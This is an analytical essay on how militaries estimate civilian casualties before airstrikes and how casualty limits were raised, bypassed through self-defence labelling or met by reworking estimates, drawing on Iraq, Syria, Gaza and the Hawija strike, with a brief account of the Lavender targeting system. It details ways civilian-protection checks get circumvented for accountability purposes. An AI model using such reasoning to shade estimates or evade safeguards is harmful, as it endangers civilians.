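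The choice of classification could matter more than any choice about density. Suppose the apartment block in the example is the target and 40 people live in the affected half. The estimate includes all 40 if the block is classified as dual-use, but none of them if it is classified as purely military. Removing them is correct if the residents have left and fighters have moved in, but if some families have stayed, the estimate leaves out the harm to them. Commanders classify the building using current intelligence, so a reviewer who sees only the casualty worksheet can't tell whether they were right.

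Analysts must also judge whether human shields are at a target by choice. They count civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into staying, and those whose status is unknown, but leave out volunteers because the American military regards them as taking part in hostilities. Analysts try to tell the groups apart by watching how people move and behave, which seems a difficult way to learn whether someone chose to be there. Counting the unknown cases as civilians is a useful protection, but only if analysts are willing to say they don't know. French doctrine also excludes voluntary shields, but CICDE adds that civilians who gather to discourage an attack, without blocking the forces, keep their protection and must be counted.

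### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It makes no allowance for malfunctions, unknown delivery errors or a pilot's decision to change tactics during the attack. It also leaves out the single shots that artillery crews fire to mark a target or correct their aim. The estimate omits secondary explosions too, which commanders are supposed to consider separately.

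Under this method, analysts leave out only those passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. They must count predictable crowds, such as people in rush-hour traffic or at a football match. Better surveillance may therefore raise the estimate by showing that a street fills up at the same time each day, and a planner who never checks will have fewer people to count.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also admit that their technical experts have not characterized the effects of debris thrown by the blast, though troops have seen it seriously endanger civilians. According to operational feedback cited in a footnote, most collateral damage incidents come from attacking the wrong target. The analyst has to confirm that the target has been identified, but others are responsible for identifying it correctly.

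Nearly all of these omissions make the estimate too low, while the generous radii raise it. Nobody can tell from the manual which effect is larger. Defense Daily quotes a 2018 study, co-written by the civilian-casualty researcher Larry Lewis, which found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data" to test its predictions. The technical group does use combat observations to work out weapon effects, but an analyst can have the correct blast radius and still be wrong about how many people are in the building.

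### The manual's own safeguards

Analysts must pass an accredited course with two exams, one on applying the method and one on policy. They then work under a certified analyst until they can make accurate estimates, and must recertify if they go a year without doing the work. A team from the military's targeting school reviews the training programmes every two years.

Under the manual, a facility with several aimpoints normally gets the rating of its worst one. The images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, although the force commander can extend this to 180 days if there is no sign of change. An analyst who invents a new way of reducing the harm must also show the result using the authorized techniques. Analysts must tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any mitigation, including where the information came from and how reliable it is.

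These rules should reduce careless errors and make crude manipulation riskier. They are weaker against an analyst who makes several defensible choices that all lower the estimate, because the analyst could justify each assumption in a briefing. The commander who hears the assumptions may also want the strike, and would then be a less independent check than an outside reviewer.

Under the manual, nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and a commander who attacks at this level accepts a significant risk of collateral damage. Yet the comparison with the NCV treats the estimate as precise, since 30 passes and 31 does not. In the apartment example, a 5% step in the affected area changes the estimate by four casualties. A difference of one is well within the method's rounding error, but it can decide who has to approve the attack.

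### Quick estimates and attacks without one

When there isn't time for a full analysis, troops can make a field estimate. The person making it is usually a controller directing aircraft from the ground, an artillery observer or an aircrew member. They normally report the result by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. Someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and those involved should record the estimate for later review.

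Field estimates don't normally use level 4, which uses smaller radii and detailed assumptions about buildings. This makes them cautious in one respect, because a strike has to pass with a larger hazard area. But the observer may be judging distances under fire and have little idea who is indoors. A later reviewer would also have less to examine than in a formal file, especially if nobody recorded why the observer thought a building was empty.

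The exception for self-defence is broader, and includes cases where troops are in contact with the enemy. It covers demonstrated hostile intent as well as attacks already under way, so commanders must sometimes decide whether an enemy is about to attack. If they decide that the exception applies, they don't need a casualty estimate below the limit before using force. The law of war still applies, and the force should last no longer and go no further than a decisive response requires.

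The rule also says that the method should not prevent commanders from attacking targets of opportunity. This doesn't make every urgent strike self-defence, and the field procedure exists for cases where planners can make a rough estimate. But urgency can lead them to skip even the rough estimate. According to Defense Daily, this happened before a 2017 strike on two snipers who were threatening Iraqi troops in Mosul.

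The manual requires no estimate for some weapons, including tank guns, machine guns, and the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target, up to a calibre of 105 millimetres. The drafters exempted these weapons on the grounds that the danger depends more on where the rounds land than on the explosion of a warhead. Replacing a large bomb with an aircraft's cannon may well reduce harm to people nearby, but nobody then has to produce a casualty estimate to compare with the NCV, so an auditor who looked only at those estimates would miss the attack.

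### What is known of the later edition

The next edition, CJCSI 3160.01C, is classified, so outsiders can't check which of these choices remain. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department dropped the NCV because it did not find such values "effective or useful". In the 2015 edition, the level 5 rating depends mainly on comparing the casualty estimate with the NCV, so the drafters must have changed that step, though they may have kept the rest of the calculation.

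Analysts still made judgments under the new edition. US Central Command told Defense Daily in 2021 that the methodology was a process carried out by trained analysts, not an algorithm or a computer program. Analysts could use software such as the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, which a 2019 Air Force document described as mandatory for assessing collateral damage from conventional weapons, but its estimates still required their direct input. Software that applies the same formula every time still can't detect whether an analyst's figure for the number of people in a building is honest.

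## What planners and officers have said about working to a limit

The manual shows how an analyst could bring an estimate under a limit. It is harder to learn what planners did in practice. Since 2003, people who worked with these limits have talked about them, a few under their own names and many more anonymously. Most saw only one part of the process, so it matters what job each person had.

### Iraq in 2003

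Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting at the start of the Iraq war, said in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that about 300 targets had estimates above the limit in January 2003. The Air Force then changed the angles of attack, fuzes and bomb sizes until only about 25 targets were still above it.

The Central Command official who spoke to Human Rights Watch gave nearly the same final figure, 24 to 28 targets. The two accounts may not be fully independent, because Garlasco had moved to Human Rights Watch before it published the figure and took some of the photographs in its report. But the figure came from a telephone interview with the official, whose command had drawn up the list.

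The official's starting count of more than 11,000 aimpoints is harder to reconcile with Garlasco's 300 targets, which would have needed about 37 aimpoints each to reach that total. The official was probably counting everything the planners reviewed, and Garlasco only the targets that exceeded the limit.

General Moseley gave his account of more than fifty strikes, all of which Rumsfeld approved, in an internal briefing and an interview. Gordon (2003) reported it in the New York Times in July 2003, in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*. Senator John Kerry later asked the Pentagon whether the approval rule still applied in Afghanistan, but he gave the limit as 50 deaths. According to Common Dreams, the Pentagon's answer was deleted from the public record.

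| Account | Estimate that needed approval | Number above the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garlasco, in Salon | 30 or more deaths | About 25 targets | All approved but two |
| Official, in Human Rights Watch | More than 30 casualties | 24 to 28 targets | 20 struck |
| Moseley, in Gordon | More than 30 deaths | More than 50 strikes | All approved |
| Kerry, in Common Dreams | 50 or more deaths | More than 50 strikes | All approved |

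Kerry's 50 is probably a slip. The senator cited Gordon's article, which gives 30 as the limit and 50 as the number of strikes.

Garlasco has given slightly different accounts of the limit. He told 60 Minutes that a strike expected to kill 29 people was no problem and that one expected to kill 30 had to go to Bush or Rumsfeld, according to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. But in an email to Salon he described high-estimate targets as those "over 30". Anyone looking for a cluster of estimates just under the limit would need to know whether to expect it at 29 or 30.

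It matters more whether the limit applied to deaths or to all casualties. The war opened with an attack on a farm where American intelligence wrongly placed Saddam Hussein. Human Rights Watch found that the attack killed one civilian and wounded fourteen, for a total of fifteen casualties. A limit of 30 deaths could therefore permit far more harm than a limit of 30 casualties.

The sources also disagree about which strikes the limit covered. Garlasco's example on 60 Minutes was a strike on Saddam Hussein, while Jehl and Schmitt reported that the rule did not cover time-sensitive raids on Iraqi leaders. Three sources give a figure of about fifty but describe the strikes differently. Human Rights Watch counted fifty strikes on leaders, Moseley counted more than fifty strikes above the limit, and Business Insider reported that Garlasco recommended fifty strikes on high-value targets. Some of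 these may be the same strikes, or later writers may have confused separate figures.

Whatever the exact figures, both Garlasco and the Central Command official describe planners changing attacks to make them less harmful. Neither says that anyone adjusted a population figure to get a target off the list. Because of the optimizer's curse, the actual reduction in harm was probably somewhat smaller than the estimated one. Neither gives the final values of the other 275 or so estimates. If many stopped at 28 or 29, that would suggest planners were working to the limit rather than reducing the harm as far as they could.

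AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* (2009) connected Afghan death tolls of 30 with the 2003 rule. These tolls are weak evidence of the rule's influence. The limit applied to estimates made before a strike, and the death toll would match an estimate only if it were very accurate. People also give 30 as a figure when they don't have an exact count. According to Salon, the limit of 30 was no longer in force by 2007.

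### What it means if nobody refuses

If each request Moseley described had independently had a 10% chance of refusal, fifty approvals in a row would happen only about once in 200 times. So the requests that reached Rumsfeld were very likely to succeed. In a book that Business Insider quotes, the journalist Andrew Cockburn concludes that approval was "pretty much pro forma". Garlasco remembers two refusals, for the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information, which both housed foreign journalists.

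But a high approval rate can also mean that planners have learned not to request strikes that would be refused. Suppose they have 100 strikes above the limit, and Rumsfeld would refuse 30 of them. The planners correctly guess 28 of those and drop them. Rumsfeld then sees 72 requests and approves 70, or 97%. The rule has stopped 30 strikes, but only two are recorded as refusals.

In 2003 the planners mostly changed strikes so that they no longer needed approval. Their going to such trouble over 275 targets is a little surprising if they expected Rumsfeld to approve everything. They may have wanted to kill fewer people, as officials at Central Command insisted. Briefing the president on 300 targets would also have been much harder than briefing him on 25, and the longer list might have drawn more questions. We can't tell from the approval rate whether Rumsfeld would have approved all 300.

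Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the American-led task force fighting the Islamic State. He told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to exceed the cut-off. He might request a value of 15, and Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

Gersten added that discussions of a target took hours when there was time for them. Going over the limit therefore meant delay rather than refusal. In the shading model, the benefit B of getting under the limit would be small for a building that will still be there next week and large for a man about to drive away. Analysts would have the strongest reason to shade an estimate when they were working fastest, which is also when they are likely to leave the least detailed records.

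### The cut-off value from 2001 to 2018

Gersten traces the casualty limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when he headed a cell that operated Predator drones. The crew had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view outside his house. A Central Command lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten's team took them for bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and four people were near the target, the commander could fire and the lawyer would have no grounds to object.

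By Gersten's account, the cut-off was meant to free commanders as much as to restrain them. He is only one witness and clearly resented the lawyers' involvement. But a fixed cut-off does give commanders this freedom, since a planner with an estimate of four and a limit of six doesn't have to ask anyone or look for a safer plan.

The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander, so an analyst who describes a man as a senior commander raises the limit for the strike without changing the casualty estimate.

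Most published values for the cut-off come from unnamed officials. In April 2016, Military Times spoke to six officials who were not authorized to discuss targeting, and to a recently retired senior officer who gave values for earlier wars. The main exception is the declassified inquiry into a March 2015 strike at Hatra in Iraq, which contains the line "NCV = 0".

| Place and period | Reported cut-off | Where the figure comes from |
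|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Garlasco and Moseley |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Retired officer, in Military Times |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, about 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Retired officer, in Military Times; BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | 0 for most targets | Gersten, in Defense Daily; Hatra inquiry |
| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in some areas | Serving officials, in Military Times |
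| American doctrine, from 2018 | None | Pentagon spokesman, in Defense Daily |

The two figures for Afghanistan need not conflict, because different operations could have different limits at the same time. The six officials said that in Iraq a higher limit might apply to an area as small as a city block and last only a few hours.

The zero limit did stop some attacks. Soon after the bombing of Syria began in September 2014, American planners had located seven buildings that the Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa. The retired officer said commanders put all seven off limits because striking them would have killed or wounded civilians nearby.

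Two things then changed, the first being how many civilian casualties commanders could accept. Officials said that before autumn 2015 commanders could accept them only in very limited cases, and that afterwards they could accept up to ten in several areas. An American intelligence source told BuzzFeed News of hearing a drone operator say that the team could shoot if the number was under ten. This account is second-hand but consistent with what the officials said.

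The other change was in who could approve a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, had confirmed that the decision on strikes that might kill civilians had moved from the head of Central Command to the commander of the task force or a deputy. According to The Washington Times (2017), a further change approved by the Obama administration in December 2016 let lower-level commanders authorize strikes that had previously needed approval from Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who then led the campaign, or other senior leaders.

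This kind of change can weaken a limit without altering the number. An estimate above the limit still has to go to someone else, but that person is now closer to the fighting, easier to reach and probably keener on the strike. Townsend denied that the new rules meant greater tolerance for civilian casualties. According to The Cipher Brief, he attributed the rise in deaths in Mosul in early 2017 to dense buildings, long-prepared defences and the many civilians still in the city. These are good reasons to expect more deaths under any rules, so it is hard to say how much the new rules contributed.

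### Talon Anvil and the use of self-defence

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that chose targets in Syria from 2014 to 2019. It sometimes had fewer than twenty people, and most of its key members came from the Army's Delta Force. The New York Times described the cell in a December 2021 investigation, which Countercurrents' *Secret U.S. Drone Strikes Massacred Civilians in Syria, Claims Report* (2021) reproduces at length. The reporters relied heavily on four current and former military officials who had dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes and who spoke anonymously.

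Before an offensive strike, the cell had to confirm that the target was an enemy and check for civilians, often by flying a drone overhead for hours. A strike to protect allied troops from an imminent threat had far fewer restrictions. Two former members of the task force that ran the cell said that from early 2017 the cell claimed self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. One of them said the reasoning was that if the cell could hit a certain kind of target at the front, it could also hit the same kind 100 miles away, since that target might be at the front one day. Two officers familiar with the classified rules said the rules included an express warning against using self-defence to get around the restrictions on offensive strikes.

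In 2016, officials in Iraq told Stars and Stripes (2021) that strikes in defence of troops or against developing threats followed less stringent procedures. These procedures therefore existed, but only the Times's sources say that Talon Anvil used them for almost everything.

A former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on the cell's missions almost daily from 2016 to 2018 said that Delta operators pressed the analysts watching drone video to report weapons or other evidence that would justify a strike, even when there was none. If one analyst refused, he said, the operators asked for another. This is similar to a planner requesting new estimates until one passes, except that the operators also told the analysts what answer they wanted.

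The same officer described a pre-dawn strike on the Syrian town of Karama in March 2017. He said a member of the cell wrote in the chat room that all the civilians had fled and that anyone left was an enemy fighter. An analyst who accepted that claim would put the number of civilians at zero before looking at any buildings. The cell then ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped on a house as self-defence. The officer's team saw women and children come out, and counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded. A Special Operations official told the Times that its strikes in the town had killed 16 fighters and no civilians.

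Several current and former senior Special Operations officers denied that the cell was generally reckless. According to a senior official who knew the task force's work at first hand, deciding whether a threat was imminent was a highly subjective matter, and some bad strikes had resulted. He added that such cases were rare and that the task force removed people who showed poor judgment.

The fullest public defence came from Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed strikes from similar cells. His *U.S. Strike Cells* (Lieber Institute, 2022) argues that the rules on self-defence set no maximum distance, and that gun trucks driving towards friendly troops are a threat while still miles away, as is artillery within range. It adds that ordinary approval could take hours, days or even weeks, which is too long for troops in danger. Bryant also cites a 2018 Pentagon review,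 which found that delegating authority did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties.

Bryant is right that distance alone doesn't prove anything. But in each of his examples the enemy is about to attack or already organizing an attack, whereas the former task force member described targets that might matter later. The article explains when a claim of self-defence would be valid but doesn't show that Talon Anvil's claims were valid. The finding about delegation doesn't settle whether they were, because a commander of any rank can misuse self-defence.

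Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty researcher, who had seen the classified figures for Syria, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties rose every year the cell operated and was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. That is consistent with the cell avoiding safeguards, but the fighting also moved into crowded cities during those years. Lewis said that strikes labelled as self-defence were "easier to get approved", but he did not say how much of the increase came from them.

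### American policy since 2018

When the Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine, some critics of civilian casualties regretted the change and others did not. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that having a number forces planners to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is lower. He may be right, but commands also choose low limits for quieter phases of a war, when fewer civilians would die anyway.

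Garlasco thought the cut-off had served little purpose because nobody checked the estimates against actual deaths. The retired general David Deptula objected to a limit of zero, saying it went well beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument concerns the total harm over a whole war, which an estimate for a single strike leaves out.

The Pentagon turned to staff and procedures instead of a numerical limit. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm required commands to collect data after strikes and use it to improve later decisions. The plan also led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and to specialist advisers at the commands.

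Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Killed Civilian Protection Program, Leading to Killing Civilians* quotes 2026 press interviews in which former personnel said that about 90% of this work had ended. Central Command's team of ten shrank to one, although the command refilled a handful of posts to help with the campaign against Iran. Officials can't formally close the Center without Congress's approval, but Bryant, who had gone to work there after defending the strike cells, said it had no mission, mandate or budget.

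The department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, still reports on civilian casualties each year. Its report for 2025 counts casualties from American-operated weapons where the department judged that civilians had more likely than not been harmed (Department of War, 2026). These counts record harm after it has happened. Outsiders can see that fewer people are checking the estimates, but because the manual is still classified, they can't see what limits, if any, commanders now apply.

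### The limits in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military raised its limits. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarizes a New York Times investigation of the change, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped choose or vet targets. Mid-ranking officers could now order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, on a wide range of targets. They could attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas before they had to wait until the men were outside and alone. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

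The military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians that its strikes could put at risk in a day. With only a limit on each strike, officers could order fifty strikes in a day, each expected to harm 20 civilians, and stay within the rules even though the expected total is 1,000. A daily limit restricts that total, and would also prevent planners from splitting one attack with an estimate of 36 into two with estimates of 18.

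From November 2023 the military tightened the rules somewhat, including by halving the number of civilians that officers could put at risk to hit a low-level target. The Times found that the rules were still far more permissive than before the war. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods.

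The casualty figures fit this account. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* repeats the group's count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. But the figures count actual deaths, including those of fighters, rather than the deaths estimated beforehand. A strike that killed 40 people may have received special approval based on an estimate of 40, or gone ahead on an estimate of ten that was badly wrong.

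The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham had already reported similar limits in April 2024, in a +972 Magazine article on an AI system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the military used Lavender to mark men as suspected militants. They said officers could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts.

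The officers described Lavender as marking men as militants, not estimating how many civilians would die. Its errors still affect that estimate, because a man wrongly marked as a militant is left out of the civilian count. The estimate is then too low by one person, which is little against a limit of 20. The legal effect is much larger, because killing a man who isn't a militant brings no military advantage, so nothing justifies the deaths of the people around him.

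### One building in the phone model

The Israeli military also changed how it estimated the number of civilians in a building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains the method. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. An automatic system compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with its level before the war, to find what share of the residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that the same share remained in every building:

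estimated people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

Suppose each apartment block in a sector has 40 residents. Phone use across the sector falls to a quarter of its old level, so the system infers that a quarter of the residents remain and estimates 10 people per block. That is under the limit of 20. It would also meet a limit of 10, so the tightening in November would not have stopped the strike.

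Now suppose those 1,000 people have gathered in 20 of the blocks because they have basements or water. Each of the 20 holds 50 people and the other 80 are empty. The model still estimates 10 people in every block.

| Situation in the target building | Estimate | People inside |
|---|---|---|
| Residents spread evenly over the sector | 10 | 10 |
| Building is one of the 20 shelters | 10 | 50 |
| Building is one of the 20 shelters, and half the phones in the sector are off | 5 | 50 |
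| Building is one of the 80 empty blocks | 10 | 0 |

The model's total and average for the sector are correct, so if the military bombed blocks at random, the estimates would be right on average over many strikes. But the military chooses a building because it believes a particular man is inside. If he is sheltering with everyone else, he must be in one of the 20 full blocks, where the true number is five times the estimate.

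A power cut makes the error worse, as the third row shows, because the system counts people whose phones are off as having left. Children and many old people don't carry phones. Because the model compares phone use before and after, leaving them out matters only if they leave at a different rate from everyone else, for example if the people who stay behind are mostly too old, too young or too ill to travel.

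The figures for residents may be wrong as well. Data that the Israeli military posted online, apparently by mistake, contained population numbers consistent with a ten-year-old census.

A drone might not count 50 people in a building correctly, but it could often tell a full building from an empty one. According to Just Security, officers typically did not watch the homes they were about to bomb, and they seem to have used other intelligence about who was inside at the time of the strike only in exceptionally rare cases. Senior officers received repeated warnings, from their own side and from American counterparts, that the method was inaccurate. After strikes, the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so it had little chance to learn how inaccurate the method was.

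### Whether a statistical estimate can be lawful

An officer who sincerely trusts a bad model may expect only ten casualties, so the legal argument is mostly about whether the officer should have sought more information. Just Security argues that the practice broke the duty to take feasible precautions because the military neither gathered available intelligence before the strikes nor checked its results afterwards.

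The article supports this by citing the Israeli Supreme Court's requirement that information used for targeted killings be thoroughly verified. It also cites an Israeli government commission that examined the 2002 attack that killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehade and 14 bystanders. The commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put proper resources into studying the expected harm to civilians.

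The Israeli military has not publicly answered the legal objection to the model, so Just Security suggests a likely reply: there may have been no feasible way to learn more in the first days of the war, a statistical estimate is better than none, and Hamas made precautions harder by hiding among civilians. The article accepts that this may hold for some strikes, perhaps many. But the duty applies to each attack, and Israel had drones and cameras over all of a small territory. On that evidence, the defence is much stronger for a hurried strike in October 2023 than for a standing practice.

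Just Security does not object to statistics in general. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of a few captured and damaged German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. The true figure was 245, and conventional intelligence had put it at 1,400. But the mathematicians needed only a total, not the location of each tank. The phone model might estimate a sector's population equally well and still be of little use for a single house. Just Security suggests combining it with surveillance before the strike and a count of the dead afterwards.

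### Which routes have good witnesses

Raising a limit is the best-documented way of getting past it. An American spokesman confirmed that approval for riskier strikes had moved down the chain of command, the Pentagon acknowledged dropping its cut-off, and the Israeli military admitted changing its rules. The exact numbers come from anonymous sources, but several groups of these sources agree that the limits rose.

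There is also good evidence that planners change the attack. Garlasco and the Central Command official give matching figures for 2003, and the officials quoted in Military Times describe night attacks and less destructive bombs in the later war. These people had reason to present their work favorably, and none of them shows how much the actual harm fell. Many witnesses also describe the change of method in Gaza, though the military may have adopted the phone model for speed rather than to bring particular estimates under the limit.

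Fewer sources support the claim that soldiers avoid the estimate by relabelling the strike. Two former task force members are the main sources on Talon Anvil's use of self-defence, and senior officers dispute the broader account. The claim is still credible because one official who defended the unit agreed that the definition of an imminent threat was subjective, and because Central Command had carried out some urgent strikes in 2003 without adequate estimates.

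The evidence that people changed an input to get under the limit is the weakest. Only one former intelligence officer accused operators of pressing analysts and replacing those who disagreed, and that accusation concerns whether people were fighters rather than how many civilians were in a building. None of these planners and officers describes lowering a population density or redrawing a hazard area for this purpose. People who had done so would have good reason to keep quiet, and if Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, some might not realize they had done it. Planners may also have seldom needed to change an input, because a general would approve the strike by telephone or the crew could call it self-defence.

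## What case files and inquiries show about estimates and outcomes

Military records may show how far a casualty estimate was from the truth, even though people who lowered an estimate to get a strike approved are unlikely to admit it. The largest public collection of such records comes from the air war against the Islamic State. The New York Times published journalist Azmat Khan's study of these records in December 2021, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces it. Through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, the newspaper had obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties from strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018.

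The military rated 216 of the 1,311 cases "credible", meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The Times visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, reporters found the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike. They checked casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

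### What the files record and leave out

In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area when the weapon was already on its way and were killed. These deaths made up only 10% of the casualties the military acknowledged. Other causes accounted for the rest, and findings from the visits differed from the files on those causes.

| Cause | In the military's files | At the sites the Times visited |
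|---|---|---|
| Attackers took civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Attackers did not detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |

The causes overlap, since a bomb can set off hidden explosives beside a family nobody had seen. The figures from the visits are also based on few cases. If they cover the 35 strikes that reporters could locate exactly, 17% is six strikes.

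The military's reviews were cursory. Reviewers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of credible cases, and the command that had approved a strike often reviewed it too. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited a site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. They relied mostly on video from the air, which is poor evidence of who is under the rubble. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* cites an internal American review in which air video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases where investigators on the ground had found them.

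Official casualty counts are a weak test of the estimates, because an estimate of zero will look accurate if the video shows no bodies, whether or not anyone died. An analyst who recorded strike imagery also told Khan that superiors often had the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target.

In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff commissioned a study of civilian deaths, which was a chance to look for patterns in the files. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote it, tried to analyse the assessments as a group, but said that almost all of the findings were cut. The published version relied mainly on interviews with the officers who did the assessments.

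Even complete case files could not show how often planners adjust estimates, because a file exists only where someone reported or noticed possible harm. American forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and most left no file. Suppose planners adjusted the estimates for 100 of 1,000 strikes, and 18% of those 100 harmed civilians, compared with 2% of the other 900. Each group would produce 18 files, so half of the files would involve an adjusted estimate even though planners had adjusted only one in ten.

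Central Command (CENTCOM) has blacked out the analysts' casualty estimates in several released assessments, so readers can't tell how far those estimates fell short. CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022) lists three homes and two sheds within range of the weapon's effects and mentions a warning about secondary explosions, but hides the result of the estimate. Another file (CENTCOM, 2022) describes a house that shared a wall with the target. CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 1574* (2022) concerns a suspected car-bomb factory in Qaim, Iraq, where observers had counted eighteen men and a child eleven days earlier. The results are missing from these two files as well.

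### Hawija: an estimate of zero

Official inquiries have disclosed more about a few strikes, of which the best documented is the June 2015 bombing of the Islamic State's car-bomb factory in Hawija. American specialists planned the attack and Dutch F-16s carried it out. Both countries then had a limit of zero civilian casualties. According to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, the commander of the Dutch detachment received this limit orally before leaving for Jordan.

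Khan uses the American military's investigation to describe how the planners met it. They "worked and reworked the target", changing the munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. They recorded a shed as the nearest civilian object of concern, although occupied apartment houses ringed the industrial zone and displaced families had recently moved into abandoned houses inside it.

The bombs set off the explosives stored in the factory, and the shock wave was visible more than 750 feet away. *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), an American summary of the investigation, reports that 136 buildings were destroyed and another 127 severely damaged. The military put the deaths at up to 70. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed 119 people affected by the strike, puts them at 85 or more.

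In the public accounts, nobody accuses the analysts of entering a false figure. Choosing a less destructive bomb reduced only the harm from the bomb itself, and the explosives in the factory were the greater danger. Because the method excludes secondary explosions, the planners could reach an estimate of zero without doing anything about the explosives.

Some of those involved knew that the bombing could cause wider harm. The U.S. Army's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* shows that the CIA agreed the site was probably an Islamic State facility but noted possible collateral damage because a residential neighbourhood was next to it. Dutch military chiefs went ahead after hearing that the impact could be greater than the official estimate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020). Dutch defence ministry documents described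 the expected knock-on effect as "not excessive given the expected military advantage".

That is the legal test of proportionality, but the Dutch limit allowed no civilian casualties. If the officials thought the secondary explosion might hurt people, the strike should have failed the Dutch test. It passed because the test used the official estimate, which left out the explosion.

A member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, later told the defence minister that planners seemed to have kept calculating until they reached zero. That is a fair description, though the published accounts mention changes to the weapons rather than to the population figures. Lewis told Khan that the military uses precise weapons to make attacks it could not have made before, not to lower the risk to civilians. Using a smaller bomb to bring a strike under the limit reduces the harm from that strike, but without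 the smaller bomb the strike might not have happened.

The Dutch were poorly placed to act as a second check. They did not belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group led by the United States, and the commission heard that their representatives sometimes had to read American material over a colleague's shoulder. Within two weeks of the strike, the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, received an American report that found it credible that the strike had killed up to 74 people, according to PAX's *Ten years after Hawija*. The commission concluded that Hennis had repeatedly misinformed parliament, as DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reported.

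### Two strikes in Mosul in March 2016

The case closest to a distorted input is a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Yabisat, a district of Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing near the target. Officials reviewing the video classified them as "transient", meaning that they passed through by day and would be gone at night. A representative of the United States Agency for International Development objected that parents in a war zone would not let children wander far, so the families probably lived at the site or beside it. The officials dismissed this and approved a night attack. Khan found that the bombs killed all 21 members of an extended family who had gathered for dinner.

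Attacking at night would protect the children if they were only passing through, but not if they lived there, because they would be at home with their parents. The military's later review nevertheless praised the timing as going beyond what the law required.

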